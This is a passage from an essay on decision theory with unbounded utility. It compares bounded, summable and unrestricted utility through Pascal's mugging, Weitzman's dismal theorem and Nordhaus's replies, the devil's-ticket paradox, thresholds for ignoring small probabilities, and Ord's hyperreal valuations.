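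An agent could also make its prior depend directly on utility, by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴸ/(1 + |U|). Its expected absolute utility is then finite whatever it values. But agents with different values can then draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. For example, two astronomers might compare a theory that predicts 10³⁰ planets with an equally simple one that predicts 10¹⁰. One doesn't care about planets and starts with even odds. The other values each planet at 1 and starts with odds of 10²⁰ to one against the larger number. If they both see evidence that favours the larger number by a million to one, the first becomes almost certain of it, while the second still gives it a probability of about one in 10¹⁴.

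One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objected to any such adjustment, arguing that probabilities should describe the world and that awkward sums are no reason to change them. Hanson's argument partly avoids this objection because it rests on how rare positions of great influence must be, whatever anyone values. Yudkowsky also looked for a reality that the combined penalties could describe. He imagined a multiverse in which simpler universes are more real and each universe divides its share of reality among its parts. A universe of 3↑↑↑3 people would then have no more reality in total than an equally simple universe of ten. If value depends on reality in this sense, this picture comes close to giving up the idea that more people make a universe better without limit.

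### Could any evidence convince the agent?

The Muggle in Yudkowsky's post, named after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, has a leverage penalty and refuses to pay a stranger who promises to save a googolplex lives. The stranger then tears open the sky to reveal a giant image of himself. The Muggle concedes that the stranger may have magic powers but still doesn't believe he can save that many people. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence, and it is far more likely that misfiring neurons produced the whole experience. Later a colleague discovers simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The Muggle rejects them because they would allow humanity's descendants to create a googolplex people.

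This problem affects every summable prior, with or without a leverage penalty. If an agent values all planets equally, an observation it had given a one-in-a-billion chance can multiply its expected number of planets by at most a billion. If it expected μ planets before the observation, then by Markov's inequality its probability of a googolplex planets afterwards is at most a billion times μ divided by a googolplex.

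The argument from hypothetical updates tries to show that such probabilities are too low. Imagine that the mugger takes you through a portal and spends several days showing you other dimensions, just as he said he would. You would presumably then think it more likely that he is telling the truth than that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance from drifting matter, complete with false memories. By Bayes' rule, your probability for his story before the trip must then have been greater than

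P(you are a Boltzmann brain) × P(a Boltzmann brain has these experiences).

By one estimate, the first factor is 1 in e^(10⁶⁶) and the second is 1 in 2^(10¹²). Their product is greater than 1 in 10^(10⁶⁶). If his story includes a promise to save 10^(10⁶⁷) lives, the expected gain from paying him is enormous even before he has shown you any evidence.

A summable agent can reply that the trip is evidence of the mugger's powers, but not of how many people he can save. It can become convinced that he travels between dimensions and remain almost certain that he cannot save that many people. One of Christiano's critics asked how anybody would learn that 3↑↑↑3 lives depended on their choice. Christiano answered that they could learn it as they might learn that 10¹⁰⁰ lives did, from a well-supported theory of what the future could contain. The dark-energy equations are an example of such a theory,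 so the summable agent's reply does not cover them.

One of two other replies Yudkowsky discusses is that the agent can respond to evidence without being convinced. If its prior for saving N people is 1/N and the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest, the probability rises to 10⁹/N. Paying the five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is, so the agent pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. This seemed suspiciously clever to Yudkowsky, though less stupid than ignoring the sky. If the prior falls faster than 1/N, as the planet distribution does, the agent would still refuse to pay when the mugger promises to save enough people.

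Yudkowsky said that he would react to the torn sky by questioning his prior, because he has limited computing power and might have miscalculated how improbable the story was. But he would do this only if the sky really opened, and being asked to imagine it does not oblige him to raise the probability now. He admitted that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards. It may be sensible for a person, but it does not help an ideal agent, whose present expectation already averages over everything it might come to believe.

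The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It holds that refusing to pay is obviously not irrational, and that such "dogmatism" is the most promising way to justify refusing. It concedes that an agent whose credences merely decay with the size of the stakes may still take some long shots, as the agent that paid for promises of 10²⁰ units did.

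Yudkowsky's Muggle rejects the dark-energy equations, but the agent can be confident without doing so. It can accept the equations and add, as in the capped theory of planet numbers, that something will prevent anyone from using them to create a googolplex people. This addition makes the theory perhaps 100 bits longer, a trivial penalty compared with a factor of a googolplex. But the agent is then practically certain that some obstacle exists, although it has no evidence of one and cannot say what it is.

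## Are the tails of real uncertainties thin enough?

Few people use a universal prior, but economists have found that ordinary statistical beliefs can also fail to make a sensible utility function summable. The result is for an agent whose utility has no lower limit. Such beliefs can fail even though economists usually predict consumption by fitting a bell curve, which has thin tails, to past figures.

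### Consumption near zero

Economists often set utility at −1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Halving consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, and cutting it to a thousandth lowers utility to −1,000. No gain can raise utility above 0.

Suppose the natural logarithm of C has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

expected utility = −exp(−m + s²/2).

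This is finite for every m and s, so utility is summable even though it is unbounded. If m is 0, expected utility is −1.005 when s is 0.1, −1.65 when s is 1, and about −5 × 10²¹ when s is 10.

Nobody knows s exactly, so the agent has to average exp(s²/2) over all the values s might have. The average is finite only if large values of s are extremely improbable. For example, suppose the agent's belief about s is the upper half of a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If m = 0, expected utility is −1/√(1 − τ²) when τ is below 1, and minus infinity otherwise.

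Statisticians usually start with much more weight on large values of s. A standard choice is to weight each s by 1/s. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, defends priors whose weight falls as a power of s, because they don't depend on the unit of measurement. If the agent knows m and makes n observations, the weight on large s falls as 1/sⁿ⁺¹, but no power of s falls fast enough to offset exp(s²/2).

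The agent's prediction for log consumption is then a Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom. It looks like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the center. John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) examines such cases. CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion, a family of utility functions that includes −1/C. Under Student's t, the expected value of −1/C is minus infinity, however many observations the agent has.

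The infinite expected loss comes from outcomes very far out in the tail. Suppose the observations put s at 0.1 and the median prediction for consumption is today's level. Each further fall in consumption by the same proportion at first adds less to the expected loss than the one before, but eventually adds more. The table shows where this change happens.

| Observations | Share of today's consumption left | Chance of falling that far |
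|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/400 | 1 in 80 million |
| 10 | 1/59,000 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50 | 1/(1.4 × 10²²) | 1 in 10⁹⁴ |

With 50 observations, consumption would have to fall to about 10⁻¹³⁴ of today's level before the tail contributed as much as everything else. The Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so it is hard to say what consumption at that level would mean.

Other utility functions give different results under the same beliefs. Bernoulli's logarithm also has no lower limit, but its expected value is finite given at least two observations. Cramer's square root has a lower limit but no upper one, and its expected value is plus infinity because the upper tail of Student's t is as fat as the lower.

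### Why learning is not to blame

This is consistent with the fact that learning preserves summability, because the agent's utility wasn't summable before it saw any data. The weights 1/s add up to infinity, so they are not probabilities (statisticians call such a prior improper), and the average of exp(s²/2) under them is infinite.

If an agent's prior gives it a finite expected utility, its expected utility stays finite as it learns. For example, an agent with a half-normal prior on s, with τ = 0.5, starts with an expected utility of −1.15, which remains finite after any set of observations. Expected utility also stays finite for an agent that is certain s is below 5. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, report Geweke as arguing that expected utility fails to exist whatever the prior. This is right for priors that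 fall as a power of s, but not for these two.

Ñíguez and colleagues multiply the bell curve by a polynomial. The resulting distribution can fit data with many extreme values and still gives a finite expected utility. Masako Ikefuji and her co-authors instead keep the heavy tails and choose a utility function compatible with them. The data may not favour either choice, since Ñíguez and colleagues note that statistical tests often can't distinguish between the competing distributions.

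### The dismal theorem

Weitzman, an economist, applied this mathematics to climate change. His "dismal theorem" is about marginal utility. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to provide one more certain unit in the future. With utility −1/C, the answer is proportional to the expected value of 1/C². If s is unknown and its prior falls as a power of s, the answer is infinite. The theorem holds even if log consumption would have a limited range, rather than a bell curve, for any known s.

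In the climate case, the unknown scale is how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases. Weitzman used 22 published studies and an allowance for gases released by thawing soils to estimate the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent, and above 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that they have to be crude because nobody has observed a planet under such conditions.

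He removed the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which society dies and utility falls no further. The floor depends on a number λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its death. If λ is 100, society would give up about 1 per cent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1 per cent.

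The floor bounds utility, but the answer still depends heavily on where the floor is. Weitzman calculates that society should give up 33 per cent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life if λ is 100, 83 per cent if λ is 1,000, and 98 per cent if it is 10,000. Nobody knows which value of λ is right. Weitzman had only estimates of what individuals pay to reduce their own risk of death, which suggest a λ of about 100, and he thought the value for a whole civilization was probably much higher.

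### Nordhaus's objections

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. He developed this criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One of his objections is to the utility function, −1/C, which is minus infinity when consumption is zero. Society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if its chance of hitting were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is a fair objection to allowing infinitely bad outcomes, which cause the same trouble as the infinite good in Pascal's wager. But it doesn't answer Weitzman, whose infinity arises even if consumption is certain to stay above zero.

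Nordhaus also looked for evidence that the tail is thin. Suppose the chance that consumption, C, falls to a fraction c of its earlier level shrinks as cᵏ. Then 1/C has a finite expected value if k is above 1, and 1/C² has one if k is above 2. He estimated k from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15 per cent, and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70 per cent. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

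These figures support him on expected utility but are less reassuring about marginal utility, because the estimate for the worst disasters is within one standard error of 2. (Nordhaus's own formula gives a threshold of 1, but that applies to the exponent of the probability density, and he estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability.) The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, so they can't show how likely the whole world is to lose 99.9 per cent of its consumption.

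Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already considered such a limit and argued that even if physics capped the temperature, nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do, so the loss of welfare would have no practical limit.

Nordhaus also points out that an infinite expected loss doesn't by itself determine what to do. For example, if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss.

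Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their particular form. Economists have since tested whether the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne, has a finite expected value in three climate models and in a collection of published estimates. They concluded that the dismal theorem holds under more realistic assumptions. But the average of any finite sample is finite, so such a test must assume that the tail continues the pattern seen in the sample.

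### How many people will there be?

Christiano worries that real beliefs about possible gains resemble a St. Petersburg game. He became unhappy with unbounded utility when he tried to estimate how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, or how bad it would be if AI with the wrong goals took over the world. When he assumed that utility is proportional to the number of people, he could find no sensible way to get coherent answers.

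He didn't give a distribution, but a simple model can produce one. Suppose a civilization's population grows at a rate g each year, and the civilization has a chance h of ending each year. To grow by a factor of x, it must survive for about (ln x)/g years, which has a probability of about x to the power −h/g. The expected final population is therefore finite only if h is greater than g. With growth of 1 per cent and a risk of 0.1 per cent, the expected population is infinite.

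Steady percentage growth can't last forever if nothing travels faster than light. After T years, a civilization that spreads in every direction has reached a volume at most proportional to T³. If the population is proportional to that volume and the annual risk h is known, the expected final population is finite, although the final population itself has no upper limit.

But nobody knows h either. If every value of h between 0 and 1 per cent is equally likely, the chance of surviving for T years falls only as 1/T, so the expected value of T³ is infinite. Uncertainty about h fattens the tail just as uncertainty about s does. More data won't thin the tail, because each year that the civilization survives makes the smallest values of h more probable.

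### The argument from physical limits

A reader of Christiano's proof suggested that only finitely many outcomes are possible. There may be a limit to how much information a given volume of space can hold, and our actions can affect only a finite region before the universe runs out of usable energy. If so, the future can go in only finitely many ways. One of them has the highest utility, so utility is summable whatever the probabilities are.

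This argument relies on several claims about physics. The limit on information comes from theoretical work on gravity and quantum mechanics, and nobody has tested it directly. Astronomers discovered only in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the reachable region is finite only if that acceleration continues and nobody can travel faster than light or create new universes. The argument also assumes that life will end at some point, because even a world with finitely many possible states could contain happy people forever. It covers only the region our actions can affect. An agent that cares about the whole universe must also consider what lies beyond that region, and space may be infinite.

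Each claim may well be true, but the argument guarantees summability only if the agent is completely certain of all of them. Any remaining doubt can make the expected number of people infinite, as the rival theory of planet numbers did.

The agent can avoid this without being certain of the claims if its beliefs also have thin tails in the case where the claims are false. But suppose the claims imply that at most 10⁸⁰ people will ever live. To keep the possibility that they are false from adding more than 10⁸⁰ to the expected number of people, the agent must put the chance of 10¹⁰⁰ people below 10⁻²⁰, and the chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people below 10⁻⁹²⁰. No physical theory has enough evidence behind it to justify that much confidence. Little more than a century ago, many astronomers thought that the Milky Way was the whole universe, but astronomers now know of billions of other galaxies.

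Another commenter proposed that an agent consider only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano replied that he could start listing ways the universe might be and never stop. The commenter conceded that this is a serious problem if each new universe on the list matters more than the last, even after allowing for its lower probability. The agent's expected utility would then depend on when it stopped listing.

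### Checking the tail

No amount of data can show that a distribution is summable, because some distributions that are not summable would produce almost the same observations, as with the capped and uncapped theories of planet numbers. Data mostly describe the middle of a distribution, so the agent has to rely on assumptions about the tails.

Nordhaus describes how a planner can check whether the tail affects a decision. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault after considering every earthquake with an annual probability of at least 1 per cent. It can repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the distance barely changes, the tail probably doesn't matter. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on the tail. But the city can lower the cutoff only as far as it can estimate the probabilities, and whether the expected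 loss is finite depends on the rarer earthquakes beyond that point.

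## How does summability compare with a bound on utility?

An agent can base its choices almost entirely on the tail of its utility distribution even when that tail is thin enough for summability. Suppose the chance that its utility is at least t is t⁻¹·⁰¹ for every t ≥ 1. Its expected utility is then 1.01/0.01 = 101, but it has about a 50 per cent chance of getting less than 2 and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 101 or more. Outcomes above 10²⁰ account for 63 per cent of the expected utility, although their combined probability is less than one in 10²⁰.

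If someone offers this agent a sure utility of 50 instead, it refuses. Its refusal depends on outcomes with utilities above 10²⁰, which it is practically certain it will never see. If it became convinced that such outcomes were impossible, its expected utility would fall below 40 and it would take the 50.

Summability also leaves the agent fanatical, meaning that no matter how small a positive probability is, the agent prefers that chance of a large enough good to any sure good. An agent that counts planets ranks a one in 10³⁰ chance of 10³¹ planets above nine planets for certain, because the gamble's expected number of planets is ten. Both options have finitely many outcomes, so both are summable and the agent has to rank them. Its beliefs about the universe affect only how often it meets such an offer. Under the planet distribution, the chance that 10³¹ planets exist is far below one in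 10³⁰, so the agent won't believe a casino that quotes those odds. An agent with a modest bound on its utility would refuse the gamble even if it believed the casino's odds.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more happy year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night. Yudkowsky had earlier described almost the same series of deals in "The Lifespan Dilemma", and credited the idea to a comment by Wei Dai.

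Any theory of how to rank gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any sure good and any positive probability, some larger finite good at that probability is better. This is fanaticism under another name.
- Timidity: however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff for which no finite increase in size makes up for a slight fall.
- Intransitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

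To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then a larger prize can make up for each slight fall in probability, and finitely many slight falls lead from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket in this sequence is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

An agent that maximizes expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. Without a limit, for any sure good and any probability p, some prize has more than 1/p times the utility of the sure good, so a p chance of that prize is better. The summable agent's utility has no limit, so it is reckless and would make all 50,000 trades if it believed the devil.

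The table compares four agents. The first two have bounded utility and value n happy years at 100 × n/(n + c), where c is the number of years that takes them halfway to the limit. The other two value every year equally.

| Agent | Trades it makes | Years on its final ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, c = 1,000 | 6 | 1 million | 99.4% |
| Bounded, c = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,003 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰³ | 1 in 22,000 |
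| Unbounded, trusts the devil | 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
| Unbounded, thinks the chance that anyone can deliver n years is n⁻¹·² | 0 | 1 | certain |

The last agent, whose utility is summable, values the devil's first ticket at about 0.63 years and the next at 0.40, so it keeps the ticket from God. But if it came to trust the devil's figures, it would behave like the agent above it. The second agent also almost certainly dies that night, because its bound is so high.

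*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post written in response to Beckstead and Thomas, takes the paradox as a reason to set formal decision theory aside when values are huge, and holds that one can violate the theory without being irrational. This would excuse a person who makes a few trades and then stops, but it gives no reason to stop at one ticket instead of the next, which is the question the devil's offers raise.

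### Infinite goods and uncertain values

Recklessness causes further trouble if infinitely good outcomes are possible. Suppose an agent is reckless about years of life and thinks that an endless life is better than any finite one. For any guaranteed number of years and any chance p, however small, it prefers a p chance of some longer finite life. It considers a p chance of an endless life better still, so it prefers any chance of living forever to any guaranteed finite life. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is unattainable. If infinity-obsessed, these descendants would use nearly all their resources to look for it instead of building a utopia.

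Summability excludes this case only because it requires every outcome with positive probability to have a finite utility. So a summable agent must either give an endless life a probability of zero or deny that it is better than every finite life. A bounded agent can avoid the problem without doing either, because it can give an endless life a utility at or near its upper bound.

A bounded agent faces a different difficulty if it is unsure which values are right. Suppose it gives some credence to several moral theories, each of which ranks gambles by expected utility, and its own preferences do the same. Suppose also that it prefers A to B whenever every one of these theories rates A at least as highly as B and at least one rates A higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive:

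U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

If even one of these functions has no upper limit, the sum normally has none either. So an agent with even the slightest credence in a theory that counts lives without limit becomes reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could instead follow only the theory one finds most probable, or reject expected utility for uncertainty about values. An agent that keeps expected utility for such uncertainty cannot avoid having unbounded utility, so summability becomes relevant again. If each theory's function is summable under the agent's beliefs, so is their weighted sum.

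### Large goods near the limit

A bounded scale flattens out near its limit, so an agent that uses one can reject a small risk even when the possible gain is enormous. If an agent values saving n lives at 100 × n/(n + 1,000), saving 100,000 people for certain is worth about 99.01. A 99 per cent chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 99, because no outcome is worth more than 100. The agent would therefore rather save the 100,000.

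One might defend this preference by saying that 100,000 lives are too precious to risk. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the original good is itself unlikely. A machine will save 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a 10 per cent chance. An engineer offers to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, but with a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. A second change raises the number saved to 100,000 when the machine works and lowers it to 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails.

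Each change looks like an improvement, but the agent with the formula above refuses the seventh. That change would save ten billion people instead of one billion in 99 per cent of the cases where the ticket comes up, and 993 instead of 994 in the other 1 per cent.

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) gives similar examples with a fair coin. In one gamble, heads creates a large number of happy lives and tails gives one person a headache. In another, heads creates vastly more happy lives, but tails gives two people headaches. If the value of the lives in both gambles is close enough to the upper limit on utility, a bounded agent chooses the first gamble to avoid the extra headache. If utility also has a lower limit, the agent may accept vastly more unhappy lives on heads so that two people get a lollipop on tails instead of one. Many people who would accept an upper limit on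 the value of good lives find it much harder to believe that additional suffering eventually stops mattering.

### Value that already exists

If an agent's utility depends on the total number of happy people who ever live, bounding that utility makes the agent's choices depend on how many have already lived. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's "Egyptology objection" is that such an agent might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding what to do today.

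The objection is correct for the formula used so far. Suppose the agent can add 1,000 happy people for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of adding 10,000. If nobody else has ever been happy, the sure option is worth 50 and the gamble about 45, so the agent takes the sure option. If a million happy people have already lived, the sure option adds about 0.0001 and the gamble about 0.0005, so the agent takes the gamble. Its choice therefore depends on how many happy people lived in the past, even though it cannot affect them.

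This doesn't happen with every bounded scale. If the utility of n happy people is 1 − e^(−n/1,000), then w earlier people multiply the value of every possible addition by the same factor, e^(−w/1,000). This factor shrinks as w grows but never changes which option is better. It also cancels if the agent is uncertain about w, provided that its options don't depend on w. However, this scale has no lower limit, so losses can have unlimited weight. Apart from changes of unit and zero point, the only smooth scales on which a known background never affects the choice between gambles are this exponential kind and utility proportional to the number of people, and neither is bounded in both directions.

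Even on the exponential scale, the past matters when an option works only if the past was a certain way. Kosonen gives examples, as do Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose historians are 99.9 per cent sure that a million happy people lived before us, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the records are forged and nobody lived before us. One policy creates 1,000 happy people if the records are genuine, and another creates ten if they are forged. On the scale 100 × n/(n + 1,000), the second policy is worth almost ten times as much as the first. Its advantage is far greater on the exponential scale, where extra lives add almost no utility after a million earlier ones.

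Beckstead and Thomas show that any timid theory has a version of this problem if goods in distant galaxies count as much as goods nearby. An unbounded agent that values every person equally doesn't have to learn about ancient Egypt, as the bounded agent does, because a million Egyptians add a million to the value of every option. But the expected number of people elsewhere, given its beliefs, must be finite, or every option has the same infinite expected value.

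### Plans that are worse for everyone

Kosonen proves that a bound can also make an agent choose a plan that is better for nobody and worse for some people. This problem arises when the agent ranks populations by their total well-being but uses a bounded utility function for gambles.

Suppose each person's prospects are as good as their expected well-being. An agent can give 1,000 people a well-being of 4.9 each for certain, or toss one coin that gives them all 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The coin toss is better for each person, because it gives them an expected well-being of 5. But suppose the agent's utility is 100 × n/(n + 1,000), where n is total well-being. The certain total of 4,900 then has a utility of about 83. A total of 10,000 has a utility of about 91, but the coin toss gives only a half chance of it, so the agent rejects the toss, which has an expected utility of about 45.

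An agent that ranks plans by expected total well-being can't make this choice. The expected total is the sum of each person's expected well-being, so a plan that raises one person's expected well-being and lowers no one's also raises the expected total. If the population's size is uncertain, this argument again requires the expected total to be finite. A defender of the bound might say that it is reasonable to avoid a risk of everyone losing together. That is a reason to consider more than each person's own prospects, but it is hard to justify the choice that way to 1,000 people who would all prefer the coin.

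### Where would the limit be?

Nobody has found a principled place to put the bound. One critic of an online defence of bounded utility argued that a bound within the range of practical stakes looks like indifference to large numbers, and that a bound far above that range makes no practical difference.

A bounded agent ignores a long shot when the value of the best possible outcome, multiplied by its probability, is less than what the agent would give up is worth. Choosing a bound therefore means choosing how improbable an outcome must be before the agent refuses to make a given sacrifice for it. Pascal thought the mugger had one chance in 10¹⁶ of keeping his promise, so a bound worth more than 10¹⁶ times his wallet would not have protected him. Kosonen makes the same point about a very high bound.

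How much the choice of cap matters depends on the agent's beliefs. In the planet example, where the expected number of planets is 2, capping utility at 100 planets lowers expected utility by less than 10⁻²⁹. A summable agent with beliefs like these would almost always make the same choices as a bounded agent with a cap of 100. For the agent with a tail of t⁻¹·⁰¹, a cap of 1,000 lowers expected utility from 101 to 7.7, a cap of 10²⁰ lowers it to 38, and a cap of 10¹⁰⁰ lowers it to 91. Summability lets this agent avoid choosing a cap, but outcomes of that size then determine its choices.

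Yudkowsky rejects any bound on the value of life, writing that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". There is no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years to a very slightly smaller chance of living vastly longer. He thus refuses to be timid, but he also found the last of the devil's tickets unattractive, so he holds two intuitions that conflict.

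The online defence reports the opposite from introspection. When its author imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to bring it closer to an optimum instead of adding a similar amount of value. If he cared only about paper clips, he says, he could always improve the world just as much by adding more. Many ordinary goods do level off. Having 1,000 friends isn't 100 times as good as having ten. But one good that doesn't level off is enough to make utility unbounded, and the number of happy people is an obvious candidate, because even if a single life could get no better, there could still be another such life.

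Imagination is also a poor guide to enormous quantities. Someone may feel that value levels off only because they can't picture the difference between a trillion people and a quadrillion. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same doubt about the feeling that long shots are reckless. Choices between gambles are better evidence, because they are what the utility scale represents. Someone who would refuse to give up a 99.999 per cent chance of a trillion happy years for everyone in exchange for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of any finite future has preferences that require a bounded utility function. Many people say they would refuse, but many also accept each of the devil's trades when they consider it separately, and no transitive ranking can satisfy both judgements.

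### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could keep its unbounded utility and ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Kosonen reports three suggested thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests one in two quadrillion and thinks the right threshold can vary from person to person.

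In its simplest form, the proposal depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could unfold in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below the threshold, and the agent would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this with "tail discounting". The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the extreme outcomes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, and uses them only to break ties. The table shows this rule applied to the gamble with a tail of t⁻¹·⁰¹.

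| Threshold | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 8.8 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 11.2 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 29.7 |
| None | 101 |

The agent's valuations no longer depend on outcomes above 10²⁰, but they depend heavily on an arbitrary number. Near the threshold, its choices are stranger than those of a bounded agent. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it would prefer a probability just above the threshold of creating one life to a probability just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a per cent. The agent would still give up any sure good for a chance above the threshold of a large enough prize. It also violates the independence axiom, and Kosonen considers the resulting money pumps perhaps the hardest problem for every version of the proposal.

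### Ranking by stochastic dominance alone

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* also lists stochastic dominance among the alternatives. An agent that follows this rule prefers one gamble to another only if the first stochastically dominates the second. The rule ranks very few gambles by itself. For example, it can't rank a 1 per cent chance of 200 planets against one planet for certain, because the gamble offers a better chance of a large prize but a worse chance of getting anything.

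The philosopher Christian Tarsney showed that the rule can settle many more choices if the agent is uncertain how much value the world contains apart from its own actions. Suppose this background value has a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides, with a scale of b. Adding a p chance of a prize y to the background then dominates adding one unit for certain exactly when

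p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 − e^(−y/b)).

If b is 1,000 and y is 200, the right-hand side is about 0.0055. A 1 per cent chance of 200 planets therefore dominates one planet for certain, which agrees with expected value. But the right-hand side never falls below about 0.001, however large y is. No prize makes a one in 10,000 chance dominate the sure planet, so the agent can refuse the mugger even if its utility is unbounded.

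In exchange, it leaves some options unranked. The rule permits both refusing the mugger and paying him, since neither option dominates the other. How many options the rule can rank also depends on the agent's uncertainty about distant places and times. If b is ten, a 1 per cent chance of any number of planets no longer dominates one planet for certain. Like the bounded agent, an agent that follows this rule has to consider value it can't affect.

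### Infinite numbers for infinite gambles

Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) leaves utility unbounded and gives numerical values to gambles that a summable agent excludes. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite ones. Each hyperreal number can be represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω.

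To value the St. Petersburg game, he adds up the contributions of all prizes up to 1, then up to 2, and so on. With prizes of 2, 4, 8, …, the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. The nth total is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but a half chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. An agent can therefore distinguish between infinitely good gambles that ordinary expected utility treats as equal.

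The method has several drawbacks, most of which Ord acknowledges. The value depends on the order of addition, and adding the contributions one coin flip at a time gives ω instead of log₂ ω. Doubling every prize gives a value 2 less than double the original. Ord suggests that adding up the outcomes by probability might avoid such problems. Some other comparisons depend on an ultrafilter, a rule that determines when two sequences represent the same number and that nobody can specify completely. He treats those comparisons as indeterminate.

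The method also violates continuity, and it still values the game above any outcome the game can produce, so the agent would still regret playing. It is also still fanatical, because any positive chance of an infinitely good option beats every finite good. An agent that gives St. Petersburg games some probability would therefore base every choice on its chances of reaching one. Ord's best guess is that the solution is a limit on what morality can demand, which would sometimes allow a person to choose an option that is not the best.

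Ord sees his method as a reason not to adopt a bound, since a bound changes an agent's preferences in finite cases to solve a problem that arises in infinite ones. This is a fair reply to someone who wants a bound only because of the St. Petersburg game, but not to someone who wants one because of the devil's tickets, which are all finite. For gambles with a finite expected value, his method agrees with ordinary expected utility except for infinitesimal differences, so a summable agent could adopt it without changing its other choices.

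### The three positions compared

The table assumes that each agent maximizes expected utility and has countably additive probabilities.

| | Bounded | Unbounded and summable | Unbounded without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee's bets | Cannot add up to a sure loss | Cannot add up to a sure loss if the envelope of the plans is also summable | Add up to a sure loss if the agent takes them all |
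| Pascal's mugger | Fails if the bound is low enough compared with the agent's doubt | Fails if the agent's belief falls fast enough as the promise grows | Wins with a large enough promise unless belief falls fast enough |
| St. Petersburg gambles | Have a finite value | Must have a probability of zero | Have infinite value, and so does any chance of playing one |
| Fanaticism | No, though a very high bound has similar effects | Yes, but the agent rarely believes the offers | Yes |
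| Freedom of belief | Any probabilities | Only probabilities with thin enough tails, which excludes the universal prior if utility is computable | Any probabilities, though expected utility may be infinite or undefined |
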